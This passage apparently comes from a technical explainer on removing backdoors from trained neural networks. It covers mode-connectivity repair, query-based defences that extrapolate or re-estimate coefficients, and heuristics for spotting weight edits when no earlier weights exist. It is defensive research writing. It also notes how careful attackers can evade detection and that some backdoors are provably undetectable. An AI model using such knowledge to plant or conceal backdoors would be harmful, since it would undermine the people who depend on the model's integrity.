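θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_M + t²θ_B.

Here θ_A and θ_B are the original and renumbered weights, and training adjusts only θ_M. A network from the middle of the curve learns to handle the clean examples, but nothing in the training encourages it to respond to the trigger. Peng and colleagues then align this network with the original and train a second curve to recover some of the lost accuracy. The renumbering matters, since in one test an older method that instead connected the backdoored network to a slightly retrained version of itself left the backdoor working along the whole curve.

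The method performed about as well as the best existing defences on three image datasets, including against attacks that poisoned only a small share of the training data. The evaluation measured accuracy on clean inputs and how often the attack succeeded, neither of which would show the loss of a rare but legitimate ability. The method probably weakens such an ability as well as the trigger, since the clean examples support the ability no more than they support the trigger.

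*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that some backdoors can be removed even if nobody can detect them. The methods only query the network, so they don't require the network's current or earlier weights, but they do require knowledge about the correct answers.

If the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input, one can get a safe answer for an input x\* by querying the network at two random points on a line through x\* and extrapolating linearly from the two outputs. For example, suppose the correct function is 2x + 1 but a backdoored network outputs 100 near x = 7. Querying it at 1 and 4 gives 3 and 9, and extrapolating to 7 gives the correct answer, 15. Repeating this with other points and taking the median protects against the few queries that return corrupted outputs. Querying only points close to x\* would not work, because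 the attacker could corrupt that whole neighbourhood.

Each query point must be uniformly distributed over the allowed region, so that the attacker cannot make most queries hit corrupted inputs. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input coordinates n, but errors can grow by a factor proportional to n. With 100 coordinates, the basic theorem guarantees an answer within 0.1 only if the network is accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this growth with a second method, which assumes that any noise in the correct answers is harmless. They also extend the basic method to polynomials.

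A third method produces a whole clean network for inputs made up of 1s and −1s. It covers functions that one can write as a sum of products of inputs in which every nonzero coefficient is fairly large. The majority of three inputs, for example, is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A backdoor that flips the answer on 0.1 per cent of inputs changes each coefficient by at most 0.002, so it cannot hide any of these four terms or create another large one. The defender finds the large terms by querying the network, re-estimates their coefficients from trusted examples, and drops all other terms. The result barely depends on which backdoor the attacker chose.

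If the correct answer differed from the majority on 0.1 per cent of inputs, the method that provides these guarantees would erase those exceptions along with any backdoor.

### When there are no earlier weights

Without earlier weights, there is nothing to match or subtract. If the network was made by further training a public model, that model can serve as a partial reference. The difference between their weights will include everything the further training changed, so a component outside the observed directions is weaker evidence of a deliberate edit.

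One can also look for unusually large weights along directions that the data do not use. The row (12, 9, −10) has a component of length 17.9 along the unused direction and only 2.2 along the others. Such an imbalance would be odd after long training with weight decay. But a network trained without weight decay may keep large components from its random starting weights, and a careful attacker can choose a smaller edit. The undetectability theorems also rule out a general test of this kind.

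Disagreement between a network and a second one trained on trusted data is poor evidence that someone tampered with either. Independently trained networks often produce different outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

The methods of Peng and colleagues and of Goldwasser and colleagues still work without earlier weights. Peng and colleagues' method requires clean examples and the original training procedure, while Goldwasser and colleagues' method requires the correct answers to have a known structure. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that their approach needs some structure. If the correct answers follow no pattern, querying the suspect network gives no real advantage over collecting a similar number of trusted examples, so the defender might as well train a new network.
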